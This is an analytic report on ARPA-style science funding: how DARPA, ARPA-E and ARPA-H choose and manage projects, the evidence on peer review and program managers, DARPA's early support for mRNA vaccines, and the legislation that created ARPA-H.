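The question about exams does the most to prevent vague promises. ARPA-H wants numbers that an independent third party can check, such as a fourfold drop in recovery time. But even a clear exam can measure the wrong thing. FDA authorization would show that ADVOCATE had produced a usable system, but not that fewer people were dying of heart disease.

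ARPA-H also asks why a program is possible now when it wasn't a few years ago, and why nobody else will do it within the next five years. ARPA-H's *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions* (2026) adds that a lack of other funding is not a sufficient reason for the agency to invest. This is sensible, since other funders may have rejected an idea because it was bad.

The two added questions make candidates think about harm before they have a program to defend. The question on misuse covers privacy, cybersecurity and deliberate abuse of the results. The Institute for Progress, a think tank concerned about the misuse of biotechnology, praised both additions in *Preventing the Misuse of Breakthrough Health Research*.

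By August 2026 ARPA-H had dropped both questions from its guide, without giving a reason there. It had also cut the prompts about dangerous uses, health inequities and civil rights from the question on risks. The remaining prompts are about whether the program will succeed, so a candidate can answer them without considering whether a successful program could do harm.

### Flexible agreements and short careers

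Standard federal agreements suit this way of working poorly. A grant usually has no milestones, while a contract lets the government demand results on a schedule but comes with detailed purchasing rules. A cooperative agreement resembles a grant but allows federal staff to take a substantial part in the work. According to *Federal Research* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, agreements called "other transactions" are generally exempt from the rules for all three, so an agency can write terms to fit the project.

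ARPA-H can let a team propose its own method, as in a grant, while tying payment to results, as in a contract. It can also negotiate who will own any inventions, which may attract companies that avoid government work. Azoulay and colleagues write that flexible contracting allows DARPA managers to commit millions of dollars almost overnight.

ARPA-H can also hire outside the usual civil service rules. According to ARPA-H's *What is a Program Manager?*, the agency bases managers' pay on their previous salaries instead of the standard federal scale. Managers serve three-year terms, renewable to a maximum of six years. Short terms bring in new ideas and give managers a reason to hurry, but they also mean people move back and forth between the agency and the fields it funds.

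Some of ARPA-H's rules address the resulting conflicts of interest. Managers must disclose their finances every year and cannot write papers with the researchers they fund. After leaving, they may start a company in the same field, but they may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled.

### When the ARPA model fits

Azoulay and colleagues identify four elements that DARPA and ARPA-E share. Each agency is flexible and largely independent of its parent department. Its program managers design programs themselves, choose projects at their own discretion, and stay involved after awarding the money.

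At ARPA-E, for example, program managers ask outside experts to score proposals but need not follow the ranking. About half the projects they chose from 2009 to 2015 would not have been selected on scores alone.

The four elements may work better together than separately. A manager takes a larger risk by funding a project that reviewers dislike, but can limit the losses from a wrong choice by stopping the project. The idea is plausible, but Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested it for public research programs. DARPA has also varied its methods. In the 1960s and 1990s it mostly relied on choosing good people, whereas Heilmeier and a later director, Tony Tether, emphasized milestones and go/no-go reviews.

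The model also needs a mission that managers can divide into measurable goals. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E would fund a design for storing electricity only if its projected cost was $100 per kilowatt-hour. "Understand the human brain" would be a poor mission because nobody can measure progress toward it.

The technology should also be young, with plenty of room to improve. Azoulay and colleagues describe this with an S-curve, a graph of a technology's performance against the effort spent on it. Suppose a new type of battery can power a car for 10 miles. The first $10 million of research raises that to 15 miles, the second to 50, the third to 85 and the fourth to 90. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again, so the line on the graph looks like a stretched S.

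Suppose an older battery already reaches 60 miles and has almost stopped improving. After the first $10 million of research on the new battery, a carmaker comparing the two would choose the old one, although the new one will overtake it with another $20 million. An ARPA agency tries to fund that early stage. But no one can know in advance how a technology will progress, and many never get past the slow start.

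Finally, there must be a gap between invention and use that private companies will not fill. New energy technologies often need expensive demonstrations and must compete with established suppliers from the start. Azoulay and colleagues contrast this with drugs, where start-ups run early trials and larger companies buy the promising ones. That weakens the case for an ARPA agency to fund ordinary drug development. The case is stronger where sales are unlikely to cover the cost, as with shared hospital data or vaccines for rare outbreaks.

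The model has weaknesses even where it suits the problem. Projects often last three years, but their effects on an industry or on public health may take decades to appear. Results depend heavily on the talent of a few managers, whose next job may not depend on whether their program worked.

### Grants, prizes and funding people

The ARPA model differs from other ways of funding research mainly in who chooses the problem and who controls the work.

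| Method | Who chooses the problem? | Who controls the work? | When does the money arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed grant | Usually the researcher | The researcher | During the project |
| ARPA program | The program manager | The performer and the manager together | As the performer meets milestones |
| Funding a person | The researcher | The researcher | Over several years, whatever the project |
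| Prize | The sponsor | The competitor | After success |

A prize also sets a measurable goal, but competitors must fund their own work and bear the loss if they fail. Prizes therefore suit problems that are cheap to work on and have a clear test of success. ARPA-H shares the risk through milestone payments, which teams receive for intermediate results even if the final product never works.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds people rather than projects and lets them change direction freely. In earlier work, Azoulay and two other economists found that its scientists produced more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists with NIH grants. This challenges the ARPA model, which gives researchers less freedom. Its defenders reply that the program manager explores instead, by trying several approaches at once and moving money toward the best. There is limited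 evidence on whether this produces better research.

### DARPA and RNA vaccines

A traditional vaccine contains a weakened virus or part of one. An RNA vaccine contains instructions, in the form of messenger RNA (mRNA), for the body's cells to make a viral protein, which the immune system then learns to attack. RNA vaccines interested the military because troops may have to go where there are dangerous diseases and no vaccines, and scientists can change the instructions quickly to suit a new virus.

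In 2011 mRNA vaccine technology was near the start of its S-curve. Scientists had tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania made mRNA that did not provoke a severe inflammatory reaction. But nobody had yet tested an mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease in people.

That year DARPA began to fund such vaccines through a program called ADEPT. In November the German company CureVac (2011) announced a four-year project with Sanofi Pasteur and a smaller French company. DARPA would help pay the total cost of $33.1 million. Sanofi took an option to license the resulting vaccines if the project met agreed criteria, so the work had a possible buyer from the start. CureVac began the first human trial, of a rabies vaccine, in 2013.

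DARPA started smaller with Moderna, an American company founded in 2010. It paid $0.7 million in March 2013 for initial work, then awarded up to $24.6 million in October for as much as five years, according to Moderna (2013). The money funded a different use of mRNA, in which the patient's cells make antibodies directly. Such antibodies would protect soldiers sooner than a vaccine, but only temporarily.

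The method protected animals from chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread. Moderna then used its own money to test it on 22 healthy volunteers and reported good results in 2019. DARPA's *ADEPT* wrongly calls this the first human trial of an RNA vaccine. The trial tested an antibody treatment, and CureVac had tested its RNA rabies vaccine in people six years earlier. DARPA also helped pay for Moderna's chikungunya vaccine, including its first human trial.

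*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) adds up the US government's direct contributions before 2020, in 2022 dollars. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that prepares medicines for emergencies, gave the most.

| Agency | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $72.0 million | Vaccine development and trials at CureVac and Moderna |
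| BARDA | $148.4 million | Moderna's Zika vaccine |
| NIH | $116.4 million | Laboratory research and some clinical trials |
| Total | $336.8 million | |

DARPA's share was 21 percent, which probably overstates its role because Lalani and colleagues counted only NIH grants directly linked to the vaccines and left out another $5.9 billion in indirectly linked grants. NIH's own scientists also helped discover which form of the coronavirus's spike protein makes the best target. That work built on decades of research into another virus and allowed researchers to map the new virus's spike within weeks in early 2020.

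Private funding was far larger. Moderna had raised more than $2.6 billion from investors and partners by June 2018, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2018). That is about 36 times what DARPA spent on both companies, although Moderna was also developing treatments for cancer, heart disease and rare genetic disorders. BioNTech, the German company that later worked with Pfizer, raised $270 million in a single round in 2018, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*. Canada and Germany had also paid for some of the underlying science.

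The FDA authorized vaccines from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech in December 2020. CureVac, which had received DARPA's support first, did not receive authorization. By March 2022 the US government had spent a further $31.6 billion on mRNA vaccines, more than 90 percent of it to buy doses.

DARPA's most important contribution may have been to interest companies in infectious disease. In 2013 Moderna planned to begin with rare diseases and cancer, and its chief executive described DARPA's project as a move into a "new therapeutic area". Lalani and colleagues also argue that DARPA's investment signaled the government's confidence in the technology. Moderna had so much private money that it might have turned to vaccines anyway, but probably later. DARPA made a well-timed bet on a technology that also depended on NIH's earlier research and much larger later investments.

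## Evidence on program managers and peer review

Supporters of the ARPA model claim that peer reviewers reject risky work, that program managers accept it, that enough risky projects succeed to justify the failures, and that stopping weak projects early saves money. Economists have studied peer review at NIH for decades, but most of the figures on program managers come from a single agency, ARPA-E.

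### Do NIH's scores predict good research?

An agency would lose nothing by ignoring reviewers' scores if they were no better than chance. In *Taking Stock*, a review of the economics of NIH funding, Sampat finds the strongest evidence that the scores are useful in a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha. They examined 137,215 grants that NIH awarded from 1980 to 2008 and counted the papers, citations and patents that followed. They also adjusted for each applicant's record, so that reviewers got no credit for favoring well-known scientists.

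A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. The gap was wider for the most influential work, with 22 percent fewer papers among the 0.1 percent most cited. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers can't recognize a breakthrough. But every project in the study had won a grant, so the results don't cover the ideas that reviewers rejected.

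In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent and reported that scores within this group did little to separate the more productive grants from the less productive. Both findings can be true, because reviewers may be able to tell a strong application from a mediocre one without being able to rank the strong ones. NIH funded only 14 percent of applications in 2013, so many of its hardest decisions fell in the range where scores help least.

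### Does peer review turn down risky work?

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment in which they assigned research proposals to reviewers, who gave lower scores to the more novel ones. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) consider the experiment's design stronger than their own, but note that it did not measure risk and could not reproduce the high stakes of an NIH competition.

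Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, checked whether NIH had funded each of nearly a million US papers published from 2010 to 2016. (Jay Bhattacharya became NIH's director in 2025.) They dated each idea in the papers by the year its name first appeared in the biomedical literature. NIH had funded more than 60 percent of the papers that used ideas 10 to 25 years old, but only about half of those that used very recent ideas and about half of those based entirely on long-established ones. In the 1990s the newest ideas had not been at a disadvantage compared with the oldest.

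The study covers published papers, not applications. NIH may have rejected the newest ideas, or scientists may not have proposed them. The two explanations are hard to separate because scientists who expect rejection have good reason to propose something safer.

Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015 to see whether NIH renewed the grant at the end of each one. Because science has no agreed measure of risk, they used four. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

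| Sign of risk | How the study measured it | Drop in renewal rate | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme results | Gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore its sources | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Change of direction | The work combines topics new to the scientist | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Standing out | The work combines topics that similar grantees don't | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

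A funder should turn down some risky projects, so a lower renewal rate for them is not necessarily a mistake. But two other results suggest that NIH was too cautious. The penalty for risk was larger in novel areas of research, where a project's value is hardest to predict. And when NIH did renew risky grants, later patents cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safer grants.

The study, however, records only which grants NIH renewed, not which scientists applied for renewal. A scientist who had changed direction might have sought a new grant instead, which would look like a penalty for risk.

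Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that NIH was more likely to renew novel work. Novel work is not necessarily risky. Their example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly easy to test. Barry Marshall did so partly by swallowing the bacteria himself. By contrast, Judah Folkman's research on how tumors grow blood vessels was so uncertain and technically difficult that few scientists followed it up for more than a decade. The complaint that committees reject new ideas is therefore too simple, because they seem more willing to accept one when the project looks likely to work.

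Sampat concludes that several studies suggest a bias against innovative research but that there is "no smoking gun", because few researchers can see the scores of rejected applications. That conclusion is fair, but four different measures of risk agree, so some bias is likely, although its size is unknown.

Critics of peer review also cite the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) found that HHMI's scientists produced more high-impact papers than similar scientists on NIH grants. According to MIT News, the study tracked 73 people, whom HHMI had funded in 1993, 1994 and 1995, until 2006. It compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects.

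The HHMI scientists also moved into new topics more often. They had more flops too, as Sampat notes, which one would expect from people who take more risks. HHMI may simply have been better at spotting talent that past achievements did not reveal. Even if its methods produced these results, the results are weak support for the ARPA model, which gives researchers less freedom.

### What ARPA-E's managers chose

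Program managers at ARPA-E are free to overrule reviewers' scores, so researchers can compare the managers' choices with the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to work out which proposals would have won on scores alone. In one program, more than half of the 22 funded projects would not have been funded.

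ARPA-E program managers were more likely to choose a proposal when reviewers disagreed about it, especially if at least one was enthusiastic. For example, a proposal with scores of 3, 3 and 3 out of 5 would tie on average with one that scored 5, 3 and 1, but a manager would be more likely to pick the second. Managers also appeared to prefer proposals that reviewers called "creative".

This is the best evidence that program managers accept work that a committee would pass over. Disagreement is an imperfect sign of risk, though, since one reviewer may have misunderstood the proposal. An agency could also fund controversial proposals without program managers, for instance by reserving some money for any project that one reviewer rates very highly. Scientists might welcome such a rule, since in an experiment that Sampat describes, they preferred proposals with more varied scores when the average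 was the same.

The projects that managers funded despite low scores did as well on average as the other funded projects on short-term measures. That is encouraging, although managers had chosen both groups. A fairer comparison would be with the high-scoring proposals they turned down, but ARPA-E never funded those. The result might also mean the reviewers' scores had little predictive value.

Evidence from NIH is mixed. In Li and Agha's data, about 1 percent of funded grants had scores so poor that NIH officials must have made an exception for them. These grants did better than expected from their scores. But Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness found that postdoctoral fellows whom NIH chose by discretion had worse careers than those it chose by score. One possible reason for the difference is that officials often made exceptions for these fellowships, while the exceptions in Li and Agha's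 data were rare and perhaps easier to get right. Unlike ARPA managers, the officials in both studies had not designed a program and recruited teams for it.

### How ARPA-E's companies fared

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows 25 young companies that won ARPA-E money in 2010. The comparison groups were applicants that ARPA-E had encouraged but eventually rejected, companies funded by another Energy Department office, and other clean-technology companies. The full sample had 1,287 firms.

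Companies funded by ARPA-E later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar firms, after adjustment for age, technology, earlier patents and earlier investment. Rejected applicants patented no more than other firms. This makes it less likely that ARPA-E merely attracted unusually inventive companies, although its managers may still have picked the most inventive applicants.

Business results were less impressive. After 2010, 52 percent of ARPA-E's companies raised venture capital, compared with 40 percent of other clean-technology firms, but a difference that small could be chance. The funded companies were also no more likely to survive, be bought by a larger firm or go public. With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. Its estimate for venture capital was compatible with anything from 30 percent less than similar firms to five times as much.

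ARPA-E's companies outperformed the rejected applicants, largely because the rejected applicants did badly. They raised only about a quarter as much venture capital as similar firms outside the two government programs. Managers may have correctly identified weak companies, or investors may have taken a rejection as a bad sign.

Of the funded companies, 56 percent had raised venture capital before their award, compared with 18 percent of those rejected. This is some evidence against describing program managers simply as risk-takers. They supported controversial proposals, but among young companies they tended to choose those that private investors had already backed.

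The patent result also calls for caution because ARPA-E's managers may have persuaded companies to file more patents. The agency promotes patents as a sign of success, and its managers can change or end an award. Anna Goldstein told Federal News Network that the goal of research is new knowledge, and that her team used patents because innovation is hard to measure early on.

ARPA-E objected that the study left out companies that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. Goldstein said it was important to know that high-risk projects had not done worse than safer ones. Matching the average would be a respectable result if ARPA-E's companies were riskier, but the study did not measure how risky each company was.

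The think tank ITIF gives a more favorable figure in *Projects funded by ARPA-E are five times more likely...* (2018). Drawing on a study by Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, it reports that ARPA-E projects produced both a patent and a paper five times as often as projects in other Energy Department programs. But the department's other offices specialize in either basic or applied research, so fewer of their projects would be meant to produce both. The figure shows that ARPA-E combines the two kinds of work, which is worthwhile, but not that its research is five times better.

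The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) credited the agency with strong leadership, program managers with real authority, and active supervision of projects. It concluded only that these features "have the potential to contribute" to ARPA-E's mission, a reasonable judgment on an eight-year-old agency. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the committee also wanted ARPA-E to rethink its work on bringing technologies to market. The later study of start-ups supports that criticism, since the companies' extra patents brought no clear business advantage.

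A small group did most of this research. Goldstein co-wrote all of these quantitative studies, and Goldstein and Michael Kearney were consultants to the National Academies' committee. Kearney discloses that he is an investor with a firm that supports some companies ARPA-E funded. The researchers needed close contact with the agency to get its records, and they report both favorable and unfavorable results. Still, the findings would be more convincing if an unconnected team replicated them at another agency.

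### Why successes are hard to count

Supporters of DARPA usually point to its most famous inventions. The agency's fiftieth-anniversary report highlighted the internet, GPS and stealth technology, among others. These are major achievements, but a list of successes can't show how many projects failed or what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

DARPA has had expensive disappointments too. Its Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, tried to develop machine intelligence and fell well short. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman wrote an account of it. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues believed they were the only academic researchers DARPA had ever allowed into its internal archives, so outsiders have had little chance to calculate a success rate.

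Even with complete records, agencies would be difficult to compare because breakthroughs are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of an agency's projects lead to a breakthrough. If it funds 100 projects, it has a 37 percent chance of producing none (0.99^100). An agency that is twice as good at choosing has a 13 percent chance of producing none (0.98^100). A long run without a breakthrough, or a single breakthrough, is therefore weak evidence of how well an agency chooses.

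By 2018, after nine years of funding research, ARPA-E had produced no success on the scale of the internet or GPS. Azoulay and colleagues argue that nobody can measure such rare results quickly enough to help Congress decide whether to keep a program. Researchers count patents and papers because they appear sooner, but a program could produce many of both without changing how people generate or store energy.

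### Does stopping weak projects save money?

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, describe an ARPA-E manager's choices to abandon, shrink or expand a project as options. In a hypothetical example, a $30 million program gives ten teams $3 million each over three years, and each project starts with a 10 percent chance of success.

After one year, finishing a project costs another $2 million. Spending that money on new projects of the same quality would buy about a 6.7 percent chance of success (two-thirds of 10 percent). The manager should therefore stop any project whose chance has fallen below 6.7 percent, regardless of how much has already been spent on it.

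Ending weak projects early works only if first-year results predict final results well. New technologies often improve slowly at first, so a strict early milestone could end the kind of project that an ARPA agency exists to support. The manager also needs good new projects on which to spend the savings.

ARPA-E's managers expanded projects more often than they cut them, so their supervision doesn't seem to have mainly saved money. It may still have improved the research by moving money toward the most promising teams. Nobody can calculate how much ARPA-E gained by canceling projects, because nobody knows what those projects would have achieved.

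### Copies without DARPA's record

The Department of Homeland Security launched its own version of DARPA, HSARPA, in 2002 to find technology that could fill gaps in the work of agencies such as the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. HSARPA's reputation has never approached DARPA's.

HSARPA's lack of independence is one plausible reason. Congress placed it inside the department's science directorate, under an under secretary, whereas ARPA-E's director reports directly to the energy secretary. This explanation fits the theory of the ARPA model, but no one has tested it with HSARPA's records. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only one quantitative analysis of any ARPA agency's internal data, and it was about ARPA-E.

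HSARPA deserves more attention than it has received. Azoulay and colleagues based their account of what ARPA agencies have in common on DARPA and ARPA-E, the two best-known examples. If HSARPA's managers had similar freedom and still produced little, freedom is not enough. If they never had that freedom, HSARPA didn't follow the ARPA model, and its record is little evidence of how well the model works.

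An older example comes from NIH, which began using contracts in the 1950s to direct research toward specific problems. Sampat recounts that a government review in 1965 found the quality of this work "considerably more variable" than that of ordinary grants. A second review in 1966, led by former ARPA director Jack Ruina, found that NIH lacked effective program managers for directed research and that peer reviewers could not handle such projects either.

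### An experiment that NIH postponed

An NIH study team recommended in 1976 that the agency run an experiment on funding "speculative, high risk research proposals". NIH's director replied that defining the terms would be difficult and put off any decision until someone found a better method. Jerome Green, who ran the NIH division in charge of peer review from 1986 to 1995, later complained that many scientists who become administrators "lose their fondness for careful experimentation".

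ARPA-E's procedures suggest how such an experiment could work. Reviewers would score every proposal in a program, and the manager would separately list favorites. The agency would fund the proposals both sides favored, then hold a lottery among those only one side chose. The same manager would supervise all the winners, so any difference in results would come from the choice of projects rather than the supervision. One program would be too small to settle the question, but ten programs with ten disputed projects each would provide 100 to compare.

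## How ARPA-H was created and fitted to medicine

The campaign for a health version of DARPA relied more on DARPA's fame and patients' frustration than on evidence about program managers. It began in 2017 with Bob Wright, a former chief executive of NBC whose Suzanne Wright Foundation focuses on pancreatic cancer. He wanted the government to create a Health Advanced Research Projects Agency, or HARPA.

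### The HARPA proposal

Wright pointed out in *Trump can deliver medical breakthroughs with one move* that pancreatic cancer kills 91 percent of the people who get it, and complained that nothing had changed in more than forty years. The Suzanne Wright Foundation added that treatments existed for only 500 of more than 9,000 known diseases.

Wright recruited Geoffrey Ling, a neurologist who had directed DARPA's biology office. They proposed an agency, HARPA, inside the health department but outside NIH, with a budget of $2 billion to $3 billion. Ling told Axios, in *The pitch for a health DARPA*, that a separate chain of command was "absolutely crucial" because people would otherwise see HARPA as a competitor to NIH. But two agencies with separate budgets can also compete for money, which weakens his argument.

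White House officials first discussed HARPA in June 2017, according to the Sun Journal. The foundation tried again in August 2019, after mass shootings killed 31 people in one weekend in El Paso and Dayton. This time it proposed that HARPA include "Safe Home", a project to find early signs of violent behavior in people with mental illness. Axios' *White House considers new mental illness project to target violent behavior* (2019) objected that most mass shooters have no diagnosis of mental illness, so even a perfect test of diagnosed patients would miss most of them. The proposal also showed how easily supporters could tie an agency without a settled mission to whatever was in the news.

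Ling and Michael Stebbins, a former White House science official, later wrote a fuller plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating the Health Advanced Research Projects Agency (HARPA)*. They argued that universities avoid projects likely to fail and that companies neglect diseases with few paying patients. HARPA could, for instance, test whether any of the roughly 2,400 drugs ever approved for human use work against other diseases. They proposed a budget of $100 million in the first year and $300 million in the second, growing to several billion a year. They noted that Congress could create the agency just by appropriating money for it, as it later did.

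### The White House plan and its promises

Biden took up the idea during his presidential campaign, and in 2021 he asked Congress for $6.5 billion to spend over three years. *A DARPA-like culture at NIH can drive biomedical and health advances* (2021) made the case for it. Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, and Francis Collins, the director of NIH, wrote the paper with two other NIH officials, one of them on loan to the White House.

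They argued that some good ideas suit neither NIH nor private companies. A project may be too risky or expensive for an ordinary grant, or too practical for a university. It may need many organizations to work together. Or its benefits may spread so widely that no company could earn enough to justify the cost.

In June 2021, Lander gave NIH's advisers the example of a hypothetical set of molecular "ZIP codes", tags that could carry a drug to any chosen type of cell and so prevent many side effects. A company might develop a tag for one cell type but would have little reason to develop the whole set, because most of the benefit would go to other companies. This argument is the most persuasive part of the plan, since it justifies public funding even if peer reviewers are not too timid.

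The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* overstated what Lander said. According to the publication's own transcript, he said that a platform like the ZIP codes "could launch 1,000 research studies and 1,000 drug applications". He was describing what one hypothetical technology could do, not promising what the agency would deliver.

Frank Pallone, who chaired the House committee responsible for the ARPA-H bill, hoped that "within 5 years of operations" the agency would have led to treatments and cures for cancer, diabetes, autoimmune disorders and mental illness, according to the Congressional Record (2022). This hope was as unrealistic as the 1970 resolution that called for the conquest of cancer by 1976. Even RNA vaccines took nine years to get from DARPA's first funding to the public. Lander and Collins were more careful, writing that a sizable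 fraction of ARPA-H's projects should fail, because otherwise the agency would be avoiding risk.

The plan also worried scientists who depended on ordinary grants. Of the $9 billion increase that Biden requested for NIH, $6.5 billion was for ARPA-H, and NCI's budget would rise by only 2.7 percent. NCI's director, Ned Sharpless, called ARPA-H exciting but warned that his institute might have to fund only the top 10 percent of established researchers' applications, down from the top 11 percent.

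### Inside or outside NIH

HARPA's supporters had wanted an agency independent of NIH, but the White House plan made ARPA-H a division of NIH. Lander and colleagues argued that the new agency's goals fell within NIH's mission, that it would need NIH's scientific knowledge, and that placing it there would avoid duplicate research and administration.

Renee Wegrzyn, ARPA-H's first director, said in December 2022 that NIH was handling its computer systems and security checks, which left her team free to set up programs (Sekar and Gallo, 2023). But an independent agency could presumably have paid NIH for the same work, so this help is a better argument for sharing services than for putting ARPA-H in the same organization as NIH.

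Lander and his co-authors also cited NIH's own successes with closely managed projects. In 2020, for example, NIH started a program that supported 32 new COVID-19 testing technologies, which together soon provided 2 million tests a day. But they admitted that such programs had taken "herculean efforts" to start, which their opponents could use as evidence that NIH was the wrong place for this kind of work.

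Keith Yamamoto of the University of California, San Francisco, told a House hearing that NIH was masterful at discovery but not at developing applications, and that building a new culture inside NIH's existing one would be "challenging at best". A former head of DARPA argued that an ARPA agency would fail if it were tightly integrated into its parent organization. The disappointing record of Homeland Security's HSARPA fits that warning, though it is only one case. Collins himself feared that ARPA-H could turn into a typical NIH institute.

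Sampat and Cook-Deegan wrote in *An ARPA for Health Research* (2021) that they knew of no strong evidence on whether the benefits of placing ARPA-H inside NIH would outweigh the risks. They added that NIH might simply not want a popular rival for its budget. They also compared the dispute with the one in 1971, when James Shannon, the former NIH director, argued that cancer research benefits from contact with research on other diseases. Shannon also warned that a special authority for one disease would distort priorities, but this concern applied less to ARPA-H because it would work on many diseases.

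Some Republicans had further reasons to keep the agency out of NIH. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republican on Pallone's committee, accused NIH of not being open about the research it funded and the origins of COVID-19. She also complained that the administration wanted ARPA-H to have 14 offices, when DARPA had six to eight.

The first appropriation, in March 2022, let the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, decide where to put the agency. He chose NIH but had ARPA-H's director report to him. In June the House voted to take ARPA-H out of NIH. A Senate committee had already approved a bill to keep it there under the NIH director. The table, which draws on Sekar and Gallo's comparison of the bills, shows both alongside the law that Congress passed in December.

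| Issue | House bill | Senate bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Separate agency in the health department | Part of NIH | Part of NIH |
| Director reports to | Health secretary | NIH director | Health secretary |
| Director's term | 5 years, renewable once | 4 years, renewable once | 4 years, renewable once |
| Location | Not on an NIH campus | Not on an NIH campus or near Washington | Not on an NIH campus; at least three regions |
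| Recent NIH staff | No restriction | Barred for three years | Barred for three years, with exceptions |
| Testimony without clearance | Yes | No provision | Yes |
| Program offices | Up to 6 | No limit | Up to 8, or more with notice to Congress |

Congress dropped a Senate proposal to require ARPA-H applicants to prove they had tried and failed to raise private money. The rule would have kept the agency from paying for work that investors were willing to fund, but it would also have limited ARPA-H to projects they had turned down, sometimes for good reasons.

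### What the rules protect

Most of the rules on ARPA-H's independence in Title 42 of the U.S. Code protect it from NIH's usual practices. Because its director reports to the health secretary, ARPA-H does not need the NIH director's approval for its programs. The secretary may also exempt ARPA-H from NIH policies. ARPA-H must request its funding separately from NIH's other accounts, although its first budget request reached Congress as part of NIH's.

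The ban on locating ARPA-H on an NIH campus serves the same purpose by keeping the two physically apart. Sampat and Cook-Deegan had recommended this separation, noting that DARPA had its offices away from the Pentagon, and suggested cities such as Boston or San Diego. In 2023, ARPA-H announced that one of its three offices would be in the Washington area, a location the Senate bill would have prohibited.

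The bluntest of these protections is a hiring rule that bars ARPA-H from appointing anyone who worked at NIH in the previous three years, unless the director finds the person "uniquely qualified". The rule stops NIH officials from moving to ARPA-H and working as they did before. It also excludes many people whose expertise was Lander and Collins's main reason for putting the agency inside NIH.

The exemption from NIH's peer review protects the program managers' freedom to choose projects. Managers must still choose on merit, weighing each project's novelty, the team's ability and the possible uses of the result. They must review each project within 18 months of the award and before paying out more money. They also need the director's permission each time they use the flexible type of agreement called an "other transaction".

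Congress included some protection against favoritism, one of the faults in NCI's virus program in the 1970s. Managers must award other transactions competitively wherever practicable. An organization with more than three ARPA-H awards in progress cannot receive another unless the director waives the rule and tells Congress. But the law does not require review by outside scientists.

Program managers can serve at most two three-year terms, which is supposed to keep the agency from growing stale. The law also limits ARPA-H to 210 staff, close to DARPA's 220 or so, to prevent layers of administration from building up. The director can exceed this limit after notifying four congressional committees.

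Other rules help Congress judge the results. The director can testify or comment on legislation without clearing the text with the White House, as long as the director presents the views as personal. ARPA-H must report each year which projects it ended and why. Congress's auditors at GAO must check every four years whether the agency duplicates other federal health research.

The law also calls for an outside evaluation by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. This improves on the 1971 Act, but ARPA-H's director develops the performance measures that the evaluators will receive, so the agency has a large say in how others judge it. The director also has until the end of December 2027 to seek an agreement for the study, which has no completion deadline. Because the law authorizes funding only through September 2028, Congress may have to decide on the agency's future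 before it sees the results.

### Little protection from the president

The president appoints the director for four years but can legally end the appointment sooner without giving a reason. The first director lost her job in 2025, soon after a new president took office. Lander and his co-authors had suggested a single five-year term, which would more often have extended into the next presidency, but a longer term would have made little difference without protection from dismissal.

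The Senate does not have to confirm the director either, though confirmation is common for senior health officials. The next part of the same title requires it for the head of the government's mental health and addiction agency. The exemption let Biden fill the job quickly, but it also lets a president replace the director without persuading any senator that the successor is qualified.

Program managers are no more secure. The director can pay them as much as the president earns, but can also remove them without the usual civil service protections. This power helps a director replace weak managers, but a director could also abuse it to punish independent ones.

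Congress therefore put much more effort into protecting ARPA-H from NIH than from the White House. The main exception is the right to testify freely, but it gives little protection to a director who expects to be fired for using it. This was understandable in 2022, because the public argument was mostly about NIH's culture and the president was the agency's strongest supporter.

### Does medicine suit the ARPA model?

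Lander and his co-authors conceded that DARPA was "not a perfect model" for health research. They listed four differences: health has many customers instead of one, biology is harder to understand than engineered systems, results depend on human behavior, and new treatments face complex regulation.

DARPA works for the Defense Department, which can say what it needs and buy the result, but a health invention may have to satisfy patients, doctors, hospitals, drug companies and insurers. Sampat and Cook-Deegan point out that a single customer also helps to set priorities. In health, hundreds of disease groups lobby to set them. The early plans for ARPA-H named cancer, Alzheimer's and diabetes, but campaigners soon persuaded Congress to add ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and others asked for a focus on rare diseases.

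Sampat and Cook-Deegan wanted ARPA-H to choose specific improvements in health, rank them openly, and work backward to the research each would need. Congress instead named no disease in the law and left program managers to propose which problems to work on. In 15 listening sessions in 2021, patients, scientists and companies had also favored technologies that would help with many diseases. Congress's approach avoids a fight among patient groups, but nobody has to explain why one health need should come before another.

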